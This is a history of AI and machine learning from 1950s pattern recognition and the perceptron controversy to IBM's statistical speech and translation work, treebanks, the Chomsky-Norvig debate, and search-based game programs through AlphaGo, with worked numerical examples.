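Pattern recognition means sorting messy inputs, such as scanned letters or radar signals, into categories. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) traces machine learning to the people who worked on this problem in the 1950s. Some of them were using the phrase "machine learning" by 1953, according to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023).

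Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested their method on the printed letters A and O, because straight lines seemed too simple and faces too complicated. They put each scanned letter through sequences of simple operations that reduced it to a number, and looked for sequences that gave one set of values for the A's and another for the O's, so nobody had to describe an A. They wanted a machine that could sort letters whose size or shape its designers had not foreseen.

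They presented this work in 1955 at a conference session on learning machines, where Newell spoke about a machine that would learn chess. The two lines of research soon split into separate communities. Military agencies and companies such as Bell and IBM paid for pattern recognition to solve particular problems, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded the AI groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford with few conditions. Many scientists saw pattern recognition as mere engineering, and Selfridge and Dinneen worked on it in their lunch hours.

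The most famous learning machine of the period was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with US military funding. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. When the machine made a mistake, training strengthened or weakened the weights. For a time Rosenblatt was as prominent as McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon.

The communities still overlapped. At the Stanford Research Institute, John Munson's group worked on reading handwritten Fortran programs while Hart, Nilsson and Raphael were developing A*. Hart then wrote a standard textbook on pattern classification with Richard Duda.

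### The perceptron controversy

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do. The simplest case fits the spam filter. Suppose the filter should flag a message that contains exactly one of the words "free" and "meeting", but not a message with both or neither. It adds w₁ if "free" is present and w₂ if "meeting" is present, and flags the message if the sum exceeds a cut-off c. The weights then have to meet four conditions:

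- Neither word: 0 ≤ c
- Only "free": w₁ > c
- Only "meeting": w₂ > c
- Both words: w₁ + w₂ ≤ c

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2c. Since c is not negative, 2c is at least c, so w₁ + w₂ exceeds c. This violates the last condition, so no amount of training can find weights that work.

A second layer solves this problem. One unit detects whether a message contains at least one of the two words, another detects whether it contains both, and the output subtracts the second from the first. But the labels on the training messages only show whether the final output was wrong, and researchers had no good general way to tell which inner weights had caused the error. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with more layers would also disappoint, but they did not prove it.

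Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against the networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that this reading of the book's proofs prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own authorities and way of allocating money. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history of the dispute.

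The mathematics supports Olazaran to the extent that the proofs did not settle what deeper networks could do. However, Olazaran used a sociological method that rests on the premise that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was likely to find the explanation in institutions. Researchers also faced practical obstacles, since nobody could yet train deeper networks well and computers were slow.

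The book also came too late to have started the separation. In a 1983 list of the choices that had shaped the field, Newell dated the split between AI and pattern recognition to 1955–65 and attributed it to a preference for problem solving over recognition (quoted in Haigh, *The History of AI*, 2024).

### What the textbooks left out

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the historian Thomas Haigh looked at how universities taught AI. He counted seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Three had written their doctorates under Minsky. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook was the most widely adopted. Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, but his book did not mention neural networks. Rich's 1983 textbook gave two sentences to learning programs that start from a random network, and dropped the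 subject because "none of them have met with any degree of success".

Rich defined AI as the study of things that people currently do better than computers. That definition included reading handwriting, but the textbook excluded a method for doing it.

Haigh slightly overstates the case in describing the early textbooks as entirely symbolic, since the seven include Duda and Hart's book on pattern classification and one by Earl Hunt that covers pattern recognition. Wooldridge (2022), a computer scientist who went back through a shelf of AI books from 1979 to 1995, found perceptrons in the 1982 volume of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, as a topic in pattern recognition. The volume covered gradient descent, the idea behind most later training methods, in one sentence.

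Wooldridge and Haigh agree that many people in AI long considered neural networks marginal. Matt Ginsberg's 1993 textbook explained them clearly but gave no training procedure, and Ginsberg doubted that the approach could work if it needed a trillion units. In 1995 Russell and Norvig gave them a full chapter with working algorithms but judged them not yet a suitable basis for AI.

### Machine learning as a branch of symbolic AI

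Interest in learning revived within AI around 1980, partly because extracting rules from experts was laborious. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They took one set from a plant pathologist and had a program derive another from about 300 recorded cases. On further cases, the program's rules ranked the right disease first about 97 per cent of the time, and the pathologist's rules about 72 per cent.

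From 1980 researchers met at a summer workshop every two years, and in 1986 they founded the journal *Machine Learning*. In its opening editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) explained that learning research had gone with pattern recognition when that field and AI separated. The new field was much closer to AI. Langley noted that it shared AI's bias towards symbolic over numerical representations, and that the idea of heuristic search through possible rules was central to it. Newell and Simon each co-wrote one of the four papers in the first issue.

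Tom Mitchell, who later wrote the standard definition of machine learning, had set out this idea of search in a 1982 paper on version spaces. Suppose each message has a sender (known or a stranger), a length (short or long) and possibly a link. A rule for spam either demands a particular value for each property or accepts any value, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. Each example eliminates the rules that conflict with it:

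1. A short message from a stranger, with a link, is spam. Eight rules fit, from one that accepts only messages exactly like this to one that accepts everything.
2. A long message from a stranger, with a link, is also spam. Length cannot matter, so four rules remain.
3. A short message from a known sender, with a link, is genuine. This eliminates the rules that ignore the sender. The two that remain are "from a stranger" and "from a stranger, with a link".

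The surviving rules form the version space, and the program needs to store only the strictest and the loosest of them. One message from a stranger without a link would now determine which rule is correct. However, a single mislabelled message can permanently eliminate the correct rule. The method also fails if the correct rule contains an "or" that none of the possible rules can express.

### One split in a decision tree

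Decision trees cope better with imperfect examples. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Ross Quinlan, who surveyed the method in the first issue of *Machine Learning*, had written a program that chooses the questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. If a share p of a group of messages is spam, the uncertainty, or entropy, of the group is

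H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. It is 1 when the group is evenly divided and 0 when all its messages are of one kind. Suppose there are eight training messages, four spam and four genuine, so that H is 1. The program tries each available question:

| Question | Yes (spam : genuine) | No (spam : genuine) | Average entropy afterwards | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
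| Is the sender a stranger? | 3 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Does it contain "prize"? | 1 : 0 | 3 : 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Did it arrive before noon? | 2 : 2 | 2 : 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For the question about the sender, each group has an entropy of −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81. The gain is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, the highest in the table, so the program tests the sender first. The word "prize" identifies one spam message with certainty but gives little information about the other seven messages.

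If the program stops there, its rule is "if the sender is a stranger, the message is spam", which is right for six of the eight messages. It could keep splitting until it got all eight right, but the last questions would depend on single messages that may be flukes or errors. Later versions therefore prune branches that are based on too little evidence.

The finished rule is as short and readable as one of MYCIN's, but the machine chose it.

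### Inductive logic programming

A decision tree asks about the properties of one case at a time, so it cannot easily learn a rule about relations between things. Inductive logic programming learns such rules in a form like Prolog's. Take the four facts about Ann's family, and suppose a person marks Ann as a grandparent of Dave and of Eve but not of Bob, and marks Carol as not a grandparent of Dave. One approach starts with a rule that is too general and adds conditions:

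1. `grandparent(X, Z).` makes everyone a grandparent of everyone, so it covers all four pairs.
2. `grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y).` still covers all four, because Ann and Carol both have children.
3. `grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).` covers only the two correct pairs.

This is the same rule a programmer typed in for the query about Ann's grandchildren. The second step excluded none of the wrong pairs, so a program that added only conditions that exclude wrong pairs would have stopped before finding the rule. Trying several conditions at once avoids this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions tried together.

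In the 1990s John Zelle and Raymond Mooney used inductive logic programming to build parsers. Their system, CHILL, started with rules so loose that it accepted many ungrammatical sentences. It used correct analyses prepared by people to identify the right and wrong uses of each rule, then learned conditions that blocked the wrong ones. CHILL did about as well as statistical parsers on the same sentences. Zelle and Mooney also adapted it to turn questions into database queries, as LUNAR had done with handwritten rules.

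### Neural networks and the NeurIPS conference

Neural network research revived largely outside the group that had founded the journal *Machine Learning*. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented back-propagation in *Nature* as a way to train networks with several layers. The procedure measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the connections to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This gave researchers a usable way to work out how the inner weights contributed to the error, which they had lacked in 1969. Rumelhart worked in psychology, and Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI.

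The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, now known as NeurIPS, began in 1987. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that symbolic methods dominated bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), so neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. Many of these specialists came from engineering and physics. One early success for neural networks was a Bell Labs system for reading handwritten digits, which became part of commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. By the 2010s NeurIPS was much larger than the AAAI conference.

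### Langley's account of the narrowing

In 1997 Langley told the AAAI's conference that machine learning had lost touch with the goals of AI. He wrote in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* (Langley, 1997) that in 1986 most people in the field recognised only certain methods, mainly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. Ten years later, he wrote, they accepted anything that improved with experience, including neural networks, probabilistic methods and programs that compare new cases with stored ones.

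Over the same period, the tasks became narrower. Around 1980 there was a good deal of work on learning to plan, perceive and understand language. By the mid-1990s most researchers studied either classification from labelled examples or reinforcement learning for simple reactions, in which a program learns from occasional rewards what to do in each situation. Langley attributed the change to companies' wish to mine their data, the elegant mathematics of one approach to reinforcement learning, and a repository of data sets at the University of California, Irvine, that made experiments with classifiers very easy.

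The repository let researchers compare methods on the same cases, which had long been difficult. In the late 1960s Munson's group had trained its handwriting system on three alphabets from each of 12 people and tested it on four others, and it identified 80 per cent of the characters correctly. Munson warned that such figures meant little beside another laboratory's, because they depended on how each group had collected, scanned and cleaned its characters. But the shared files suited tasks with a single right answer for each case, which a plan or a conversation does not have.

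Langley had done this kind of work himself and had reason to regret its decline. Other accounts confirm parts of his story. Mendon-Plasek finds that researchers before the 1980s rarely justified learning programs by their percentage of correct answers, so the reliance on scores was new. The interest in classification was older. Selfridge and Dinneen were classifying letters in 1955, and from the late 1950s pattern recognition researchers borrowed statistical decision theory, which assigns a numerical penalty to each kind of mistake. The change that looks like a narrowing of AI research can therefore also be seen as pattern recognition returning to its original problem.

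Other areas of AI also turned to statistics. Haigh describes a wider move towards probability, which Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks did much to start. Langley also acknowledged that research on learning for language, vision and speech had grown considerably. The specialists doing this research did not call themselves machine learning researchers.

### Why the older methods fall outside the field

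Search, logic programming and rule-based language processing are not machine learning, most simply because machine learning by definition requires a program to improve with experience. A* does not find better routes with repeated use, and SHRDLU did not improve with conversation. The definition does cover programs that use these methods and also learn, such as Samuel's checkers program, which searched, and CHILL, which parsed with rules. The field also did not apply the definition strictly. For example, Langley's 1986 editorial included work on scientific discovery, although it involved "no learning in the narrow sense", because it raised many of the same issues.

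Separate institutions explain the distance between researchers who might have had much to discuss. The evidence is good for the 1950s and 1960s, because Mendon-Plasek uses what pattern recognition researchers published at the time to document their different training, funding and conferences. Newell's testimony is weaker because it is retrospective and its dates vary. Mendon-Plasek (2021), in *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning*, cites a 1982 remark in which Newell said machine learning researchers had split off by 1955, whereas the 1983 list gives a ten-year span for the split. The institutional explanation fits the symbolic researchers of the 1980s less well, because they built their workshops and journal within AI.

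Standards of evidence also differed. A machine learning researcher tests a program on cases it has not encountered and reports a score. The important result for A* is a proof that its route is the shortest, and for alpha-beta pruning, a proof that it chooses the same move as full minimax. Test scores can show how fast these programs run, but they add nothing to either proof. Munson's warning and Langley's complaint are first-hand evidence that researchers cared about this difference. It cannot have caused the original split, because comparable scores only became common in the 1980s. It was also never complete, since MYCIN had been evaluated with a scored test on new cases.

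The poor reputation of the name AI came last. At the AAAI's 1984 meeting, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which money for AI disappears and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. These figures mostly reflect the English-speaking world. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

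The evidence that this stigma led people to adopt the name "machine learning" is much weaker. The phrase was three decades old by then, and researchers founded both the journal and NeurIPS while interest in AI was near its height. Haigh reports that Wooldridge, as chair of the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested. They may have been avoiding the name "AI", but they also had large conferences of their own and little need for another.

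## Language processing turns to statistics, 1970s to the 2000s

Statistical language processing uses probabilities estimated from large collections of speech and text. "Red house" appears in English text far more often than "house red", so nobody has to write a rule that adjectives come before their nouns. IBM applied this approach to speech in the 1970s and to translation in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s it dominated language processing research.

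### IBM's speech group

According to Frederick Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and recognising speech seemed likely to need a lot of computing. Jelinek, who led the group from 1972, was a specialist in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably. Managers assumed that the group would need linguists, though Jelinek later joked that the system improved every time he fired one. They lent the group three, one of whom promised to "just make a little grammar" of English but never did. All three returned to their old department around 1978.

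ARPA started a speech programme in 1971, and Allen Newell was one of the main people behind it. Most of its teams relied on hand-written rules about sounds, grammar and meaning. In *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of the media scholar's history of language processing, Green (2026) describes the ARPA and IBM efforts as relatively isolated from each other. Jelinek thought the best ARPA system was Dragon, which James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, had built using statistical methods. He was not a neutral judge, since IBM later hired them both.

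### The noisy-channel formula

In information theory, a noisy channel is anything that distorts a message on the way to its receiver, such as a bad telephone line. Jelinek's group treated speech in the same way. A speaker has an English sentence e in mind, and the voice and the microphone turn it into a signal f. The recogniser receives f and has to find the most probable e. Bayes' theorem gives

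P(e given f) = P(e) × P(f given e) / P(f)

The signal f is the same for every candidate sentence, so the recogniser can ignore P(f) and pick the sentence with the largest

P(e) × P(f given e)

The group called the first factor the language model. It is the probability that anyone would say the sentence at all. The second factor, the acoustic model, is the probability of this sound if the speaker did say it. Suppose someone swallows the last consonant of a request, which leaves two candidates:

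| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please send me the report | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| Please send me the rapport | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.0000003 |

The sound fits "rapport" three times better, but the request for a report is 200 times more likely to begin with. The first product is about 67 times the second, so the recogniser prints "report". (Real sentences and recordings have far smaller probabilities.)

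For the acoustic model, the group cut each recording into slices a hundredth of a second long and matched each slice to one of 200 typical sounds. It then used a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of states. At each step the model either stays in its state or moves to the next, and produces one of the 200 sounds, with probabilities estimated from recordings. It can stay in a state longer to account for slow speakers. The model is "hidden" because an observer has only the sounds, not the states.

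Finding the best sentence was still a search problem. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ sequences of ten words, so the program extended promising beginnings and dropped the rest. Like most heuristic searches, this could miss the best answer.

### Word counts and where the text came from

At first the group avoided estimating P(e) by inventing a small artificial language whose probabilities it knew exactly, with sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 the group switched to IBM's internal correspondence and needed a model of real English. John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, suggested trigrams.

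A trigram model assumes that each word depends only on the two words before it. More generally, an n-gram model uses the previous n − 1 words. To estimate how likely "report" is after "me the", the program divides the number of times "me the report" occurs in a collection of text by the number of times "me the" occurs. If the counts are 10 and 200, the estimate is 0.05. Multiplying the estimates for all the words in a sentence gives P(e).

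If "me the invoice" never occurs in the collection, its estimated probability is zero, and so is that of every sentence containing it. The recogniser could never print such a sentence, however clearly someone said it. Collecting more text helps only slowly. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports about 75 million different trigrams in the text for a later IBM system, whose vocabulary allowed nearly 18 trillion. More than 70 per cent of those found had occurred only once.

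The group's remedy, known as smoothing, was to take a weighted average of the estimates for the trigram, the last two words and the last word alone. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, "invoice" follows "the" 0.2 per cent of the time, and "invoice" makes up 0.01 per cent of all words. The estimate becomes

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00061

which is small but no longer rules the sentence out.

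Little text existed in machine-readable form in the 1970s. According to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, IBM's largest supply was 100 million words of documents that it had transcribed to defend itself in antitrust cases. A project summary from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science gives the group's outlook as "There's no data like more data." Li argues, in a passage that Green quotes, that IBM adopted these methods before the data for them existed and so helped create the demand for data.

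By 1984 the group had a system that recognised 5,000 words if the speaker paused between words and had first trained it on their own voice. Jelinek recalls that it ran in close to real time on special processors. Haigh writes that a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence, though this may describe an earlier version.

ARPA classed its speech programme as artificial intelligence, but IBM did not class Jelinek's work that way. The method is machine learning under Mitchell's definition, since the recogniser improves as its designers give it more recordings and text. But AI researchers of the 1970s mostly expected a machine that handled language to reason from knowledge of grammar and of the subject under discussion. IBM's recogniser had no representation of either, and its designers thought they were solving a problem in communications engineering. When IBM's Watson beat human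 champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, largely by finding phrases statistically similar to the clues, the company did call it AI.

### Translation as a noisy channel

In 1987 the group began to apply the same formula to translation from French. It treated every French sentence f as an English sentence e that the channel had garbled. The translation model can be crude because it only has to suggest the right English words, which the language model can then put in order. In one test, the group split 38 short English sentences into single words, and a trigram model restored 24 of them exactly. The model put eight more in a different order that kept their meaning.

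The Canadian parliament has to publish its proceedings in English and French. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French, and extracted three million pairs of sentences by comparing sentence lengths. Nobody had marked which French word went with which English word. The program estimated this by repeated guessing, as a collection of only two pairs can show:

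- the house / *la maison*
- the flower / *la fleur*

1. At the start all word translations are equally likely, so the program credits half of each French word to each English word beside it. "The" collects a half for *la* from both pairs, and a half each for *maison* and *fleur*. Its probability of becoming *la* is therefore 1/2, and its probability of becoming *maison* is 1/4. "House" is equally likely to become *la* or *maison*.
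2. "House" is now twice as likely as "the" to produce *maison*, so the program credits two thirds of *maison* to "house". The probability that "the" becomes *la* rises to 3/5, and the probability that "house" becomes *maison* rises to 4/7.
3. Further rounds raise both numbers again.

The full model also estimated how many French words each English word produces and where they go in the sentence. From the parliamentary text, it estimated that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*. It also gave "hear" a 99 per cent chance of becoming *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" That estimate was correct for the Canadian parliament but would be wrong for almost any other text.

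To test translation, Brown and colleagues limited the vocabulary to 1,000 English and 1,700 French words and tried 73 new sentences from the same proceedings. They judged 35 of the translations, or 48 per cent, to be reasonable, although only four matched the official version exactly. Another 27 were ungrammatical. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, about 60 per cent fewer than typing the translations from scratch. That figure leaves out the time needed to read a bad translation and work out what is wrong with it.

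Many translation specialists thought the idea was a mistake. When the group submitted its first results to a leading conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the field had recognised the idea as mistaken by 1950.

*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, set out five models of increasing complexity. The first covers only which words translate which. The later ones add word positions, the number of French words per English word, and classes of words that tend to move together, and the last excludes impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same place. Except in the first model, training could settle on poor values if it started from bad guesses, so each later model started from the values of the one before it.

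IBM's full system, Candide, learned from 2.2 million sentence pairs. By then the group had reintroduced some hand-written linguistic rules, which replaced names and numbers with placeholders, reduced verbs to an infinitive and a tense marker, and rearranged "my aunt's pen" to resemble the French *le stylo de ma tante*. Without such rules, the program had to learn the translations of *parle* and *parlent*, two forms of the same verb, separately.

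### The ARPA evaluations

In the early 1990s, ARPA funded three translation systems, including Candide, and compared them with commercial products such as the rule-based SYSTRAN. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 test, in which the systems translated 22 news articles, mostly about company mergers. Eleven native English speakers rated each sentence for fluency (how well-formed it was) and adequacy (how much of a professional translation's meaning it contained), and answered questions about the content to measure comprehension. All scores run from 0 to 1.

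| Measure | Candide, 1992 | SYSTRAN, 1992 | Candide, 1993 | SYSTRAN, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| Adequacy | 0.575 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.743 |
| Comprehension | not comparable | not comparable | 0.729 | 0.813 |

Candide produced better English, but SYSTRAN conveyed more of the meaning. SYSTRAN had benefited from more than twenty years of dictionary work, while Candide was about five years old and had been trained mostly on parliamentary debates, which made it poorly suited to translating news about mergers.

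The January 1994 round included more commercial systems and used a different scoring formula. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that a commercial system called XLT beat Candide on fluency (0.554 to 0.524), adequacy (0.786 to 0.638) and comprehension. SYSTRAN had the lowest comprehension score of the French systems, 0.684 to Candide's 0.781. Statistical translation had quickly become competitive, but it had not yet beaten systems built by other means when much of the field began to adopt it.

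### Treebanks and shared tests

A hand-written grammar allowed two analyses of "Fruit flies like a banana" and gave no reason to prefer either. Counting how words are used in text gives a reason, because "fruit flies" is usually a pair of nouns, while "time flies" is usually a noun and a verb. To count these uses, a program needs a treebank, a collection of sentences in which people have marked word classes and phrases.

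IBM commissioned a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, from the University of Lancaster in 1987. Jelinek wanted quantity more than quality. He preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators because he expected their errors to cancel out. He also lobbied the Defense Department for an American collection, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Mitch Marcus led work there on the Penn Treebank, which became the standard resource for English. Its first version contained more than 4.5 million words, over half of them annotated for phrase structure.

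Researchers could now train parsers on one part of the treebank and test them on another. An IBM researcher organised a committee to agree on a score, PARSEVAL, which compares the phrases a parser finds with those the annotators marked. If the annotators marked five phrases and the parser finds four, three of them correct, its precision is 75 per cent and recall is 60 per cent. ARPA's programmes spread the practice of giving every team the same data, task and scoring method.

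Li thinks this practice favoured statistics for a reason other than quality. In a passage that Green quotes, Li writes that statistical work produced "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". The ARPA translation scores are consistent with this, since Candide gained influence without winning. A rule-based system could be scored on the same test, so shared tests did not exclude hand-written rules. But they favoured systems that could be improved quickly and repeatedly, which was easier when a team could retrain a program than when specialists had to revise its rules.

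The share of statistical papers at meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, rose from very little in the mid-1980s to a large majority twenty years later. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), an essay by the computational linguist Kenneth Church, plots two independent counts that show the rise and cites an analysis of 16,500 papers that dates the start of the shift to 1988. Church helped to start a workshop on large text collections in 1993 and recalls that its founders wanted only "a seat at the table". The workshop grew into a conference that eventually resembled the ACL's own. Church attributes some of the welcome for statistical methods to the AI winter, when funders liked an approach that promised small but reliable results.

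### What linguists objected to

Noam Chomsky had argued against statistical models of grammar long before IBM's work. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he thought a statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English, although any speaker accepts the first as grammatical and rejects the second. This argument works against raw counts but not against models that generalise to unseen sequences. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained such a model on newspaper text, and it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

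Chomsky's point about distance was harder to answer. In "The keys that the woman with the red hat left on the table are mine", eleven words separate "keys" from "are". A trigram model predicts the verb from only the two preceding words, "the table", so it prefers "is". Hidden Markov models can track some agreements over any distance, but Chomsky proved that no model with a fixed number of states can handle clauses nested inside one another without limit. Church replies on behalf of the engineers that such sentences are uncommon and that attempts to handle them broke more cases than they fixed.

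Church nevertheless thought that the statistical researchers, himself included, had won too completely. They had picked the "low hanging fruit", and textbooks had stopped teaching the arguments against their methods, so the next generation might not know where those methods fail. He suggested that the field alternates between statistics and theory every couple of decades, and that theory might return in the 2010s.

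Researchers also disputed whether statistical models explained language. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky complained that statistical researchers counted approximating unanalysed data as success, and that other sciences do not. In an interview the following year, he compared this to replacing a physics department with videotapes of what happens outside the window, from which a computer might learn to predict the next scene very well without anyone learning any physics.

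Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered Chomsky in the 2011 essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig pointed out that search engines, speech recognition and translation all relied on statistical models. He also argued that describing facts accurately is part of science, and that languages, as products of history and habit, may have no simple underlying theory.

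Norvig was clearly right about engineering. Better translations cannot settle the rest of his disagreement with Chomsky, though, because Norvig wanted to explain what people write and say, while Chomsky wanted to explain the ability that lets a child learn a language from far less speech than a computer needs.

### What large language models kept

The return to theory that Church expected did not happen. Instead, neural networks replaced word counts, and large language models, like IBM's trigram model, give a probability to each possible next word. Li's *Read an Excerpt from "Divination Engines"* traces this task back to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov predicted successive letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Researchers still use IBM's terms "language model" and "perplexity", a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next.

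Researchers have mostly abandoned the rest of IBM's methods. A neural network can use thousands of earlier words and treats similar words similarly, so it can handle unseen sequences without a separate smoothing step. It also usually gets agreement right in sentences like the one about the keys. Neural translation systems, which became dominant from about 2016, generally estimate P(e given f) directly instead of reversing the problem. Church's objections to n-grams do not apply to these networks, but Chomsky's demand for an explanation remains unmet, since nobody can extract a theory of English from a network's weights.

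Hand-written rules survive mainly where there is too little text to learn from. A few linguists can write rules for a language with some tens of thousands of speakers, which is too few to produce millions of translated sentences. Researchers in Tromsø, in northern Norway, maintain dictionaries and grammar rules for the Sámi languages, which they use in spelling and grammar checkers. The open-source system Apertium uses rules to translate between related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan.

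Language models may narrow even this niche. In 2023, researchers gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers, and tested how well they could translate the language. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

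Grammatical categories remain in use as labels. The Universal Dependencies project applies one scheme of word classes and grammatical relations to treebanks in more than 150 languages. Researchers use these treebanks to train parsers and to test whether a language model's internal numbers distinguish subjects from objects, although the model was not trained on those labels.

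## Search and logic since 1990, alone and combined with learning

Search remained in use after statistical methods replaced most hand-written grammars. Chess programs overtook the world champion in the 1990s with very little learning, and programs that solve logical formulas became routine tools in industry. When developers added trained networks to such programs, the networks mostly guided the search instead of replacing it.

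### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) counts the win as a landmark success for symbolic AI.

Deep Blue ran the alpha-beta search of the 1950s on special hardware. Thirty processors of an IBM supercomputer searched the top of the tree. They passed the positions they reached to 480 chess chips, which searched the last few half-moves and scored the leaves. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. With 35 moves per position, a full minimax search of that many positions would not have completed seven half-moves. Deep Blue reached about twelve, and followed forcing lines much further.

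Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features. The designers created most of them, and set most of the weights, by hand. They also used two automatic tuning programs. One varied selected weights and flagged the features whose weights never settled, so that people could redesign them. The other adjusted the king-safety weights by comparing the moves Deep Blue rated highest with moves that masters had played. Deep Blue also gave bonuses to moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. These parts meet Mitchell's definition of machine learning, but they were small, and Deep Blue did not improve through its own play as Samuel's checkers program had.

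### Monte Carlo tree search

The same approach failed at Go. A Go position allows about 250 moves, so looking four half-moves ahead means examining almost four billion sequences of moves, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Go also has no equivalent of counting pieces, because the value of a stone depends on the stones around it. Nobody could write a good evaluation function.

Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, estimates a position's value by playing random games from it. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

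1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves down the part of the tree already built.
2. Add a new position at the end.
3. Play a quick, largely random game from there to the finish. This is a playout.
4. Record the result at every position along the path.

The program has to divide its playouts between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule picks the move with the highest

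score = w/n + √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts through that move, w is how many of them it won, and N is the total for all moves. The second term is a bonus for neglected moves. Here are three moves after 20 playouts:

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Share won | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.72 |

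The program tries C next. If C loses two playouts in a row, its score falls to 1.13, and the program tries B. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Plaat, who had written minimax programs, recalls how odd Monte Carlo tree search seemed, because programmers had learned to check every move and it deliberately left some out. The method played Go much better than minimax, but progress then stalled around the level of a strong amateur.

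### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between people, then improved it through games against itself. The value network, trained on positions from such self-play games, estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a playout.

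The policy network makes the tree narrower, because the bonus for a neglected move now also depends on the network's probability P for that move:

bonus = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

With c = 1 and 100 playouts so far, an untried move with a probability of 40 per cent gets a bonus of 4, and one with 1 per cent gets 0.1. The value network lets the program judge a position without playing on to the end, which makes the tree shallower. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Plaat writes that experts had thought play at this level was at least ten years away.

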